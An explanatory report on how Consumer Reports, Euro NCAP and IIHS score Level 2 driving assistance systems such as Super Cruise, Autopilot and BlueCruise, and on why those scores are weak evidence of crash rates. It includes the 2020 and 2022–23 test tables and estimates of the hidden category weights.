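# Consumer-test scores for active driving assistance systems and what they say about real-world safety

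## What Level 2 driving assistance is and what a safety score would have to show

Active driving assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate an ordinary passenger car while the driver stays responsible and must keep watching the road. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are well-known examples. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale that engineers and regulators use for such technology, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Active driving assistance systems are at Level 2, partial driving automation. Consumer Reports calls these systems active driving assistance (ADA), and United Nations vehicle rules call them driver control assistance systems.

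According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of its review of the electric car market, around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had a Level 2 system, up from less than 1% a decade earlier. Most of these systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Cars with hands-free systems made up 10% of 2025 sales in China and 6% in the United States.

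Three organisations publish results that buyers often read as safety rankings. Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit membership organisation, puts each system through dozens of tests on its own track and on public roads and combines the results into one overall score. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, grades systems from Entry to Very Good on how well the car assists and how it protects people when something goes wrong. It publishes these *Assisted Driving gradings* separately from its star ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates only the safeguards that help drivers use the technology properly, from good to poor. None of the three bases its results on crash counts, so whether better results go with fewer crashes is a separate question.

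### What the system does and what the driver still does

A driver on a motorway sets a speed, say 70 mph, and a following distance, and switches on two functions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds 70 while the road is clear, slows to 55 if a lorry doing 55 moves into the lane, and accelerates back to 70 once the lorry has gone. Lane centering assistance (LCA) makes small, continuous steering corrections to keep the car near the middle of its lane. Either function alone is Level 1. The two together are Level 2, and if one temporarily stops working, the car is back at Level 1, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rulebook for approving these systems. Lane centering differs from lane keeping assistance, which usually means a brief nudge when the car is about to cross a line, but Consumer Reports' *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020) used "lane keeping" for both.

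The driver does nearly everything else, including watching the road, judging whether the system can handle the situation, and taking over at once if it cannot. Roadworks and stopped emergency vehicles are typical situations it may not handle. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor". Under the UN regulation, too, the system assists the driver but never replaces them, so responsibility does not move to the car or its maker.

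In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a critical response from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), stresses that the driver still carries the whole legal responsibility. EU governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

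Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is separate from Level 2 assistance, although most cars with Level 2 assistance also have it. AEB brakes only when a collision is imminent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the previous edition of the standard, does not count such features as driving automation, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. AEB is also far more common than Level 2 assistance. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), which pools equipment records from nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market, excluding Tesla, found AEB in 94% of model year 2023 cars and active driving assistance in 34%. Drivers mostly leave AEB on, and IIHS (2024) links it, together with forward collision warning, to 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes in one Nissan model.

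A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, does all the driving within a limited area, and the person inside is a passenger. The IEA counts about 8,000 robotaxis in around 20 cities. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system that let drivers look away from the road in dense motorway traffic, with ten seconds' warning before they had to take the wheel again, but dropped it in early 2026 in favour of more widely usable Level 2 features. A robotaxi fleet's crash record mostly reflects how safely the system drives, while a Level 2 car's record reflects the combined performance of the system and the driver supervising it.

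### The design features under test

Much of what the test programmes score concerns the driver. Direct driver monitoring means using a camera to check the driver's eyes or head. Ford's BlueCruise has an infrared camera, and the car gives a visual warning and a chime if the driver looks away from the road for about five seconds, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*, the write-up of its 2022–23 tests.

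The cheaper alternative is to sense hands on the steering wheel. In the same tests, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla cars went about 30 seconds with no hands on the wheel before the first audible alert. Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist 2 went 2 minutes and 15 seconds, which is more than two and a half miles at 70 mph. A hand on the wheel is also weak evidence of attention, since a light resting hand prevented an alert in most of these cars even if the driver was looking elsewhere.

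A system's operating domain is the set of roads and conditions its maker designed it for. Some makers prevent drivers from using the system outside that domain. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, checks the car's position by GPS and works only on suitable roads such as divided highways. Other makers leave more to the driver. Consumer Reports could use Tesla's Autopilot on roads with a single line down the middle, where it often steered too close to the unmarked edge.

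With shared steering, lane centering stays on while the driver turns the wheel, for example to move over slightly to avoid a pothole. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that the Ford and Nissan systems it studied work this way, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stop steering as soon as the driver starts. The Tesla driver then has to switch lane centering back on. The General Motors system can resume by itself, sometimes after a lag, once the driver has stopped steering and the car is back in the middle of the lane.

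In standby, the system has stopped steering but may start again without a command. Consumer Reports marked down Volvo's Pilot Assist for going into standby often and without a clear warning. Adaptive cruise control kept holding the speed, so the car still felt assisted, and drivers kept glancing down at the instrument panel to check whether the system was steering.

### From a design to a crash

None of these features prevents or causes a crash directly. Each works, if it works at all, through a chain of events on the road:

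1. The system drives well or badly.
2. People use it on some roads and not others, often or seldom.
3. The driver keeps watching, or stops.
4. When something goes wrong, the driver takes over in time, or does not.
5. If the driver does not, AEB may still prevent the crash or soften it.

Testers can fairly easily see whether a car holds its lane through a bend or brakes smoothly when another car cuts in. But crash risk depends on how often the system meets something it mishandles over many thousands of miles, and tests are short. Consumer Reports' public road loop is 50 miles long, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 miles would appear on roughly one lap in twenty. IIHS tests safeguards more than driving skill, and its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) specifies flat, straight roads with clear lane lines, in daylight and without rain or snow. These conditions make measurements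 easier to repeat but are poorly suited to finding rare failures.

Track testers can learn little about how drivers use a system. They can establish that it will switch on along a narrow, winding road, but not how many owners switch it on there. We also can't infer much about use from whether a car has the system. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation as an option or as standard, and PARTS found it in about a third of the cars its members built, but most drivers turn it on only occasionally, according to IIHS. A car is "equipped" if it has the system, and the system is "engaged" if it was switched on at the time in question.

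The third link, whether the driver keeps watching, is where a test can look more informative than it is. In the IIHS procedure, a test driver follows a script, announcing each step aloud and using a foam block in place of a phone, while cameras record when each alert arrives. This measures the alerts precisely, but not how an owner behaves after six months with the car. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks, and that people who supervise automation that works well soon come to trust it too much. The UN regulation warns that the better the system is, the more likely the driver is to relax. It also acknowledges that monitoring can currently detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect that a driver's mind has wandered.

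Testers can only partly measure whether a driver would take over in time. They can measure how hard the driver must turn the wheel to override the system, or what the car does if the driver never responds. But the test driver knows what is coming, so they cannot measure how long a surprised driver would need to notice the problem, work out what it is and act.

AEB is well suited to a test track, where the car can brake for a dummy vehicle or pedestrian. The programmes differ on whether it should count towards the result. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), the protocol now in force, includes collision avoidance in its points, whereas Consumer Reports left active safety systems out of its 2020 test. Either choice is defensible, because AEB may well decide whether a driver's lapse ends in a crash, but it normally protects the car whether or not the driver has engaged the Level 2 system.

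A rough formula shows why the links have to be considered together. For crashes that begin with a mistake by the system,

$$\text{crashes per engaged mile} = m \times d \times b$$

where $m$ is the number of dangerous mistakes per mile, $d$ is the share of them that the driver fails to correct in time, and $b$ is the share of those that AEB fails to prevent. Take two imaginary systems. The clumsy one makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and because its drivers do not trust it they miss only one in 1,000. The smooth one makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, but its drivers have stopped paying much attention and miss one in 50. If AEB prevents half of the remaining crashes in both cars, the clumsy system crashes once in 2 million miles and the smooth one once in 1 million. The smooth system drives ten times better and crashes twice as often. The numbers are invented, and real drivers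 may not relax nearly so much. But a test that measured $m$ perfectly, and nothing else, would rank these two the wrong way round.

### Three meanings of "the score reflects safety"

People who say a score reflects safety may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The reliability claim is that the score measures its own criteria consistently, so another team repeating the test on the same car would get about the same result. This is presumably part of the reason IIHS runs nearly all of its tests three times. A programme can fully support this claim without any crash data.

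The plausibility claim is that the criteria could reasonably be expected to affect safety. An effect is quite plausible for a camera that detects a driver looking at a phone, and less so, though still conceivable, for a comfortable following distance or a well-labelled button.

Buyers usually care about the outcome claim. It holds if higher-scored systems have fewer or less severe crashes per mile than lower-scored ones, with comparable drivers, cars and roads. This claim can be false even if the first two are true, as in the example of the smooth and clumsy systems, where smooth driving is a plausible cause of safety and a tester could measure it very reliably.

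The outcome claim is hard to test mainly because it requires per-mile crash rates from comparable cars and comparable driving. Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven and the kinds of road and driver involved. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that drivers use mainly on motorways will look safe next to ordinary driving even if it prevents no crashes. Cars with and without the system can also differ in other equipment. IIHS found lower crash rates in Nissan Rogues with partial automation, but the differences were greatest in the dark, and the cars with the system were also more likely to have better headlights.

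Counting all the miles that equipped cars drive, whether or not the system is engaged, avoids some of these problems but dilutes the system's measured effect. Suppose owners engage a system for a tenth of their miles and it halves their crashes on those miles. If those miles were as dangerous as the rest, the overall crash rate would fall by only 5%. If they were motorway miles, which are safer to begin with, it would fall by less. A benefit or harm of that size could easily go undetected.

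Even a sound ranking of systems would not show whether using any of them is safer than driving without one, which requires a comparison with human drivers, attentive or not, driving unaided. Suppose system A has two crashes per million miles, system B has three, and the same drivers on the same roads have one and a half without either. A deserves its higher score, but its owner would still be safer leaving it off. It is also possible that every system improves on unaided driving and that the differences between them are too small to matter to a buyer. When IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer, it is addressing the comparison with unaided driving, so a buyer cannot use that finding to choose between A and B.

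## Consumer Reports' 2020 test of 17 systems

Consumer Reports first ranked active driving assistance systems in October 2018, when it compared four. General Motors' Cadillac Super Cruise came first with 4 out of 5, ahead of Tesla's Autopilot with 3, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with 2 and Volvo's Pilot Assist with 1, according to Electrek's *Cadillac’s Super Cruise ranked as best automated driving system by Consumer Reports* (2018). Autopilot had the best mark for driving. But Laursen's *Cadillac—Not Tesla—Wins Top Honors in New Test of Driver Assistance Systems* (2018) reported that it had the lowest possible mark for keeping the driver engaged, while Cadillac got full marks for making clear when the system was safe to use.

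In the summer of 2020, Consumer Reports ran a much larger version of the earlier test, with 17 systems and 36 tests, and the same two systems ranked highest. It published the ratings in October and a longer report for the car industry in November. The industry report added an eighteenth system, an aftermarket device called the Comma Two. Scores are out of 100.

| System | Car tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
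| Comma Two OpenPilot | 2020 Toyota Corolla with the device | 78 |
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 2018 Cadillac CT6 | 69 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 2020 Tesla Model Y | 57 |
| Ford/Lincoln Co-Pilot 360 | 2020 Lincoln Corsair | 52 |
| Audi Driver Assistance Plus | 2019 Audi e-tron | 48 |
| Mercedes-Benz Driver Assistance | 2020 Mercedes-Benz GLS450 | 46 |
| Subaru EyeSight | 2020 Subaru Outback | 46 |
| Hyundai Smart Sense / Kia Drive Wise | 2020 Hyundai Palisade | 46 |
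| BMW Active Driving Assistance Pro | 2019 BMW 330i | 44 |
| Porsche Active Safe | 2020 Porsche Taycan 4S | 41 |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 2019 Volvo S60 | 41 |
| Toyota/Lexus Safety Sense 2.0 | 2020 Toyota Corolla | 40 |
| Honda/Acura Sensing | 2020 Honda CR-V Hybrid | 40 |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 2019 Nissan Leaf Plus | 40 |
| Volkswagen Driver Assistance | 2020 Volkswagen Passat | 39 |
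| Land Rover Driver Assist | 2020 Range Rover Evoque | 38 |
| Buick/Chevrolet Driver Confidence | 2020 Buick Encore GX | 36 |
| Mazda i-Activsense | 2020 Mazda CX-30 | 27 |

Lienert (2020), for Reuters, and Gastelu (2020), for Fox News, reported the same scores for Cadillac, Tesla and Ford.

Thirteen of the 17 carmakers' systems scored within 12 points of each other, between 36 and 48, a range no wider than the gap between Cadillac and Tesla. Consumer Reports gave no margin of error, so buyers have little reason to give weight to small differences, such as the one between Porsche (41) and Volkswagen (39). The manufacturer isn't much of a guide to a system's score either, since General Motors made both Cadillac's system, which scored 69, and Buick's, which scored 36.

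Consumer Reports has since retested, ranking Ford's BlueCruise first and Tesla about in the middle. The 2020 ratings are still useful because the industry report lists every test, so readers can see what went into a high score.

### What the testers did

Consumer Reports bought all the cars anonymously, and its testers drove hundreds of miles in them before testing. On the organisation's track in East Haddam, Connecticut, the testers used new lane markings that imitated awkward stretches of real road, so they could drive each car at the same obstacle repeatedly. They also drove a 30-mile loop of neighbourhood streets and freeways on public roads, which was shorter than the loop used in later tests. Because traffic varies from lap to lap, they drove the loop several times to check that the results were consistent.

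Twenty of the 36 tests concern capability and performance, and 13 of those concern steering. Testers counted how often the car touched a lane line and how often it crossed one, at 35 and 55 mph on the track and at 45 and 65 mph on the road. They drove it through four obstacles on the track and three on the road, including merges and splits, and measured how far it strayed from the middle of the lane. They also recorded how much of the time the system was in standby or off.

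The other seven capability tests cover speed control. In one, a car cuts in from the next lane and later moves out again, and testers assess how promptly adaptive cruise control brakes and then accelerates. Mercedes-Benz did best on this test. Others cover how smoothly the car speeds up and slows down, how long it holds the brakes at a stop, what happens if the driver presses the accelerator, and whether the driver can choose a suitable following distance. Consumer Reports marked the Buick down because even its shortest following distance was too long.

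Four tests concern keeping the driver engaged. Two cover what the car's driver monitoring senses, how quickly it makes the driver look at the road, and whether a driver can trick it. The third covers steering shared between the driver and the system, both within the lane and across a line. The fourth covers changes between on, standby and off, and whether the car clearly warns the driver of them.

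Seven tests cover ease of use, four on controls and three on displays. Subaru and Volvo, for instance, lost credit because a short press of the button changes the set speed by 5 mph, and drivers have to hold it down to change the speed by 1 mph. Three more tests assess whether it is clear when the system is safe to use. One covers whether the car enforces a low-risk operating domain, one covers the owner's manual, and one covers the information the driver gets from the car while driving.

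The last two tests deal with an unresponsive driver. In one, the driver ignores the visual warnings and testers time how long the car takes to give an audible one. The other covers what the car does next, such as whether it stays in its lane, slows to a stop, puts on its hazard lights and calls for help. Nissan's system braked hard to try to wake the driver. Mazda's had no escalating series of warnings.

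Each test produces a mark from 1 to 10, based on measurement, expert judgement or both. Another team counting lane-line touches with the same car and track should get much the same number. The experts who judged whether a following distance was "adequate" or a control "intuitive" had already driven the cars for hundreds of miles. Their judgements are a reasonable way to compare 17 control layouts, but weaker evidence of what a first-time owner would find easy. The industry report leaves out most of the raw counts and times behind the marks, although Consumer Reports offered to license some additional data.

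### How Cadillac beat a system that drove better

| Category | Number of tests | Cadillac | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and performance | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| Keeping the driver engaged | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Ease of use | 7 | 6 or lower | 7 |
| Clear when safe to use | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Total (out of 100) | 36 | 69 | 57 |

Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot is now a ‘distant 2nd’ to GM Super Cruise* lists all five of these category marks for Tesla. Cadillac's marks for capability and for handling an unresponsive driver come from Slashdot's *Consumer Reports* (2020), a discussion thread quoting the technology site Ars Technica, and from Brown's *Consumer Reports Tested Active Driving Assistance Systems. Who Won?* (2020). Tesla's 7 for ease of use was the best of the 17 systems, so Cadillac's must have been lower.

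Tesla starts with a narrow lead. Autopilot stayed close to the middle of the lane and handled merges and splits better than any other system, on the track and on the road. Its display, which shows lane lines and surrounding traffic, also helped its score for ease of use, although the car's only screen is in the centre of the dashboard rather than in front of the driver.

Cadillac's Super Cruise scored higher than Tesla's Autopilot on driver engagement. Super Cruise used an infrared camera to check that the driver's eyes were open and looking forward, while Autopilot checked for force on the steering wheel. Tesla's driver also had to pull quite hard to override the steering, which Consumer Reports thought would discourage people from intervening. Cadillac still scored only 7. Super Cruise went into standby as soon as the driver steered at all, and did not always resume easily. Autopilot handled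 this better, because it was clearly either on or off and gave an audible warning whenever it switched off.

Super Cruise and Autopilot differed most on whether it is clear when the system is safe to use, scoring 8 and 2 respectively. Super Cruise worked only on divided highways that General Motors had mapped, about 200,000 miles of road at the time, and it could warn the driver before a lane merge or other complex situation. Autopilot, like the Audi, BMW and Volvo systems, would operate even in residential areas on roads with only a centre line. Super Cruise also scored higher on handling an unresponsive driver, where Tesla lost credit mainly because its first audible warning came late.

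How much each category counts therefore matters a great deal. More than half of the tests are about capability. If every test had counted equally, Tesla's category marks would have given it about 72, not 57. Averaging the five category marks gives 54, which is much closer to the published total. So the nine tests on engagement, clarity and unresponsive drivers, a quarter of the 36, clearly counted for much more than a quarter of the score. (The weights themselves come up again with the 2022–23 test.)

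According to Flierl's *How EyeSight Ranks With Top Luxury Cars*, Audi and Lincoln matched Cadillac's score of 8 for capability but finished 21 and 17 points behind it, respectively.

Kelly Funkhouser, who headed Consumer Reports' testing of automated cars, called the camera the critical difference, Lienert reported. Consumer Reports credited it directly for driver monitoring, again under "clear when safe to use" because a car that watches the driver's eyes is safe to use in more situations, and a third time under "unresponsive driver" because the camera triggers the warnings. Standby also counted several times, which hurt the scores of most systems, including Cadillac's. Such overlap is hard to avoid when one feature has several effects, but it means that much of Cadillac's 12-point lead rests on the premise that a camera of this kind keeps drivers attentive. The tests only established what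 the camera detects and when the car gives a warning.

### The Comma Two

The Comma Two, a $999 device from the California startup Comma.ai, scored highest. It runs open-source software called OpenPilot and works through hardware already in the car, such as the radar. Its driver-facing camera has infrared lights so that it works at night.

Testers fitted the device to a 2020 Toyota Corolla LE. It scored 38 points more than Toyota's own system, which scored 40 in the same model. The device kept the Corolla near the middle of its lane and came close behind Tesla on the obstacles. Its camera and Cadillac's were the best driver monitors in the test. It also stayed on while the driver steered and then brought the car back to the centre of the lane, which neither Cadillac's system nor Tesla's did well.

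Its speed control was worse. It had one fixed following distance, switched off if the driver pressed the accelerator, and accelerated and braked harshly while trying to hold a constant speed. A system can evidently drive roughly in some respects and still score well above the others if it monitors the driver and shares the steering.

Consumer Reports left Comma's device out of the October ratings and did not recommend such modifications to consumers in general. It included the result in the industry report to show carmakers another approach. The score of 78 applies only to the device in a Corolla. Stumpf (2020), who had bought Comma's products for a Honda, pointed out in *Consumer Reports Ranks This Aftermarket Driver Assistance Kit Above Tesla Autopilot* that some Hondas limit the steering force available to the device much more than some Toyotas do.

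### Which cars, and which version of the system

Other brands' scores have the same problem as Comma's. Each brand's score came from one car, and where Consumer Reports owned several cars with the same system, it used the highest-scoring one. It wanted to show the system's best performance across a brand, and it acknowledged that results vary between models, trims and equipment packages. But this method favored brands with more suitable cars in the test fleet, because they had more chances at a good score. If two cars from the same brand typically differ by even three or four points, this could change the order of much of the middle of the table, where scores are close together. The combined "Toyota/Lexus" score also came from a Corolla, so Lexus buyers were not seeing a result for a Lexus.

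Cadillac's 8 for capability may not be directly comparable with Tesla's 9. Six of the steering tests took place on the track, and Super Cruise works only on mapped highways. In 2018 Consumer Reports could not test it on the track, according to Digital Trends. AAA (2020), the US motoring organisation, evaluated a 2019 CT6 only on public roads because the system would not engage on a closed course. The 2020 industry report does not explain how Consumer Reports handled the track tests for its own CT6. If the testers left them out, Cadillac's score came from fewer tests, and probably from easier roads, than Tesla's. This would not affect the categories in which Cadillac built its lead, but the evidence that its system drives nearly as well as Tesla's would be weaker than the scores suggest.

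The CT6 was a 2018 model, the oldest car in the test, and the Tesla was a 2020 model. One commenter in the Slashdot thread wrongly accused Consumer Reports of comparing the latest General Motors software with a 2018 Tesla. SlashGear's *Cadillac Super Cruise Vs Tesla Autopilot Test Asks The Big Attention Question* reported that General Motors already had an "Enhanced" Super Cruise on the way, with easier activation and automatic lane changes, and that the CT6 lacked the hardware for it. So people who bought an Escalade with Super Cruise because of the CT6's score of 69 were buying a newer version that Consumer Reports had not yet scored.

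Software is the more serious problem for anyone checking the results. Consumer Reports tried to test each system with the latest updates and presented the scores as a snapshot of the market, but it did not list the software versions. Tesla in particular updates Autopilot over the internet, and an update can change the steering, the warnings or the roads where the system can be used without changing the name or model year. Another team that bought a 2020 Model Y six months later could have got different scores even if neither team made a mistake.

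The tests left out automatic lane changes and parking, as well as AEB and other active safety systems. Consumer Reports tested Tesla's standard Autopilot, not its Full Self-Driving package. Owners of better-equipped Teslas could fairly object that the score omitted features they used, but leaving those features out kept the comparison to two functions that all 17 systems shared. Including automatic lane changes might not have raised Tesla's total, because they would have added new ways to go wrong as well as new capabilities.

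### Testing what drivers expect

Buick and Mazda finished last partly because Consumer Reports tested their steering systems on lane centering, which they were not designed to do. The systems act only when the car is leaving its lane, and they could not complete the track obstacles.

Consumer Reports based its reasoning on surveys of its members in 2018 and 2019. Drivers expected any system that steers to keep the car in the middle of the lane, regardless of what the engineers intended. Those with departure-only systems said their cars ping-ponged between the lines. Consumer Reports concluded that people would switch such systems off and lose any benefit they offered.

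This makes sense as advice to a buyer who wants lane centering, but it is much weaker as a statement about safety. A Mazda driver has to steer the whole time, so the steering creates little of the risk that worried Consumer Reports about Autopilot, which is that drivers relax because the car steers so well. Mazda's system did have failings more relevant to safety, such as the lack of escalating warnings. But its score of 27 is low both because the system is poor and because it isn't really the kind of product being tested, and a reader cannot separate the two from the total.

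Member surveys influenced the tests more widely, because Consumer Reports wanted systems that were safe and that people would like and use. Systems earned credit for adjustable acceleration and for a choice of following distances. Some of these features could help safety indirectly, for example if a clear display lets a driver notice sooner that the system has stopped detecting the lane. People may use a pleasant system more, but that improves safety only if driving with the system is safer than driving without it, which none of the 36 tests measured.

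### The argument over capability and restriction

Many critics thought the test should have mainly measured how well the systems drive. Tesmanian, a Tesla enthusiasts' site, took the strongest position in *Tesla Autopilot Again Misunderstood by Consumer Reports*, arguing that only capability should count and that Super Cruise's dependence on maps cast doubt on its win. Electrek (2020) found the rankings accurate for the systems its writer had driven and agreed that Tesla needed better driver monitoring, but wanted capability to carry more weight than the other categories.

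A modest change of that kind would not have put Tesla first. Based on the published whole-number scores, and with the other four categories weighted equally, capability would have to make up nearly two thirds of the total for Autopilot to overtake Super Cruise, even if Cadillac had scored the minimum for ease of use. Tesla comes first only if safeguards hardly matter, a view Tesmanian held but Electrek did not share.

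Consumer Reports argued for weighing safeguards heavily because drivers will stop watching the road whenever a car makes that easier. Its manager of safety policy, William Wallace, made this argument in a summary of the results quoted by The Detroit Bureau, a car news site. He warned that without checks on the driver, the systems' "safety risks could end up outweighing their benefits". On this view, a capable system needs more supervision than a clumsy one because drivers trust it more. That is a plausible reason to rank Autopilot below Super Cruise, but it doesn't show that the gap should be 12 points, or that the same reasoning should separate two systems that both rely on steering wheel sensors.

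Commenters on Slashdot had a sharper complaint, that Super Cruise gained credit for working in fewer places. This is true of the test of whether the car enforces a low-risk operating domain, where refusing to engage earns credit. One commenter went further and imagined a program that never switches on, giving it top marks for ease of use, clarity and driver engagement. Such a system would fail most of those tests, because it would have no driver monitoring, no steering to share and no display of lane lines. The Comma Two is a better counterexample, because it beat Super Cruise by nine points even though Super Cruise was the only system that restricted drivers to a prescribed set of roads.

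Whether blocking a system on certain roads should earn credit depends on whether the system makes driving there safer or more dangerous. If Autopilot made driving on residential streets safer, for example, blocking it there would lead to more deaths. The same commenter suggested scoring systems on how much they reduce the likelihood of an accident, multiplied by how often drivers are likely to use them. This is close to what a buyer worried about safety would want to know. To calculate it, Consumer Reports would have needed crash rates for each system on each kind of road and data on how much owners used it there, and its 36 tests included neither.

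## Consumer Reports' 2022–23 test and the weights behind its totals

Consumer Reports' next large round of tests also did not measure crash rates, but its write-up gives every system's marks in all five categories, which is enough to estimate how much each category counts toward the total. In January 2023 Consumer Reports ranked 12 systems tested between September and December 2022, with Ford's BlueCruise first. In October 2023 it added five more, tested that summer: systems from Jaguar/Land Rover, Lucid and Subaru, and updated versions of Hyundai's and Nissan's. There were now 40 tests instead of 36, and the road loop was 50 miles instead of 30, but the five categories stayed the same.

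| System | Total | Capability | Engagement | Ease of use | Clear when safe to use | Unresponsive driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford/Lincoln BlueCruise | 84 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| General Motors Super Cruise | 75 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Mercedes-Benz Driver Assistance | 72 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| BMW Driving Assistance Professional | 69 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Toyota/Lexus Safety Sense 3.0 | 65 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
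| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 63 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Volkswagen/Audi | 62 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 61 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lucid Highway Assist | 59 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Rivian Highway Assist | 59 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Hyundai/Kia/Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 59 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Subaru | 59 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 58 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
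| Honda/Acura | 58 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Jaguar/Land Rover | 53 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Volvo/Polestar Pilot Assist | 53 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Hyundai/Kia/Genesis Highway Driving Assist | 47 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Tesla's Autopilot gained four points on its 2020 score but fell from second place to eighth. Electrek's *Ford snags CR crown from GM in driver assistance rankings* reported it in seventh place in January. The January totals in *Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise Rank Highest In Consumer Reports ADA Test* (Smith, 2023) match the October ones, so Autopilot fell from seventh to eighth only because Nissan's new system entered above it. The middle of the table is again crowded, with nine systems, from sixth place to fourteenth, within five points of each other.

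Ford's win over General Motors was controversial. According to Axios' *Ford, GM, Mercedes beat Tesla on driver assistance tech* (2023), Jake Fisher, Consumer Reports' senior director of auto testing, said Ford won because its driver can steer without switching the system off and because the system works in far more places, although it may then require hands on the wheel as well as eyes on the road. The Axios writer had tried both systems and preferred General Motors', which felt more confident. The Drive's *Battle of the Bots* reported complaints on social media that General Motors' Super Cruise scored lower for capability than Ford's BlueCruise, even though Super Cruise can tow a trailer and BlueCruise cannot. Consumer Reports again left out automatic lane changes, along with any reaction to traffic lights.

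Fisher's second reason is somewhat at odds with the 2020 industry report, in which Consumer Reports recommended that carmakers limit these systems to low-risk roads such as divided highways. BlueCruise doesn't follow that advice, yet it scored 9 for making clear when it is safe to use, while Super Cruise, which still does, scored 8. Consumer Reports said ordinary roads are acceptable for BlueCruise because it has a camera and requires hands on the wheel in certain situations. The score for Lucid's system suggests how much the camera matters in this category. Lucid's system works only on a mapped set of roads, much like Super Cruise, but drivers can switch its camera off, and it scored 3, the same as Tesla's.

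### How much each category counts

Consumer Reports does not give the category weights in the write-up of either round. The weights below are estimates from the published marks.

Mercedes-Benz's system and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 differ only in capability, where Mercedes-Benz scored 10 and Nissan scored 8. Both scored 5 for engagement, 5 for ease of use, 3 for clarity and 6 for how they handle an unresponsive driver. Their totals are 72 and 63, so each capability mark seems to be worth 4.5 points, which would make capability about 45% of the total.

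The scores of two other systems limit that figure. Toyota's four marks other than capability are all 5 or lower, so its total could reach 65 only if capability counted for at least 37.5%. Tesla's other marks are all 3 or higher, so its total would have been higher than the 61 it received if capability counted for more than about 52%.

With capability at 45%, a reasonable set of weights for the rest is 20% for engagement, 10% for ease of use and 12.5% each for clarity and an unresponsive driver. In points,

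$$\text{total} \approx 4.5C + 2E + U + 1.25S + 1.25R$$

where $C$ is the capability mark, $E$ engagement, $U$ ease of use, $S$ clear when safe to use and $R$ unresponsive driver. For Ford this gives 40.5 + 18 + 6 + 11.25 + 7.5, or about 83, against a published 84. The formula reproduces all 17 totals to within three points and misses by about one point on average. Its worst miss is Toyota, at 62 instead of 65.

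Other weights fit just as well. Raising engagement to 25% and setting the last three categories at 10% each fits slightly better, with a largest miss of 2.5 points. Setting capability at 50%, engagement at 20% and the rest at 10% each also stays within three points. Rounding is one reason that different weights fit. A published 8 could be anything from 7.5 to 8.5, and half a mark in every category adds up to five points on the total. In the worst case, rounding would widen the possible range for capability's weight to roughly 24% to 61%. Jaguar/Land Rover and Volvo have the same total, and their marks differ only in that Volvo has one more for capability and one fewer for engagement. If the published marks were exact, an engagement mark would be worth as much as a capability mark, which contradicts the Mercedes-Benz and Nissan pair.

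The other reason is that scores for engagement and clarity rise together. Ford and General Motors scored 8 or 9 in both, while no other company scored above 6 for engagement or 4 for clarity. It is therefore hard to tell how much each category contributes to the two leaders' advantage. The conclusion that capability has the largest weight is much safer than any of the exact percentages.

On these estimates, about half of Ford's nine-point lead over General Motors comes from one extra mark for capability. If capability counted for a little over half of the total, and the other categories kept their relative weights, Mercedes-Benz would overtake General Motors' Super Cruise, which came second. It would overtake Ford's BlueCruise only if capability counted for about three quarters.

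The large weight on capability makes the total hard to read as a safety score, because Consumer Reports itself argues that drivers pay less attention when a system drives well. Mercedes-Benz finished third with the highest capability score and only 5 for engagement. Capability should probably count for something, since better steering leaves fewer mistakes for the driver to catch, but nobody has shown that this benefit outweighs the loss of attention by the ratio used in the totals.

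### Whether Tesla improved by four points

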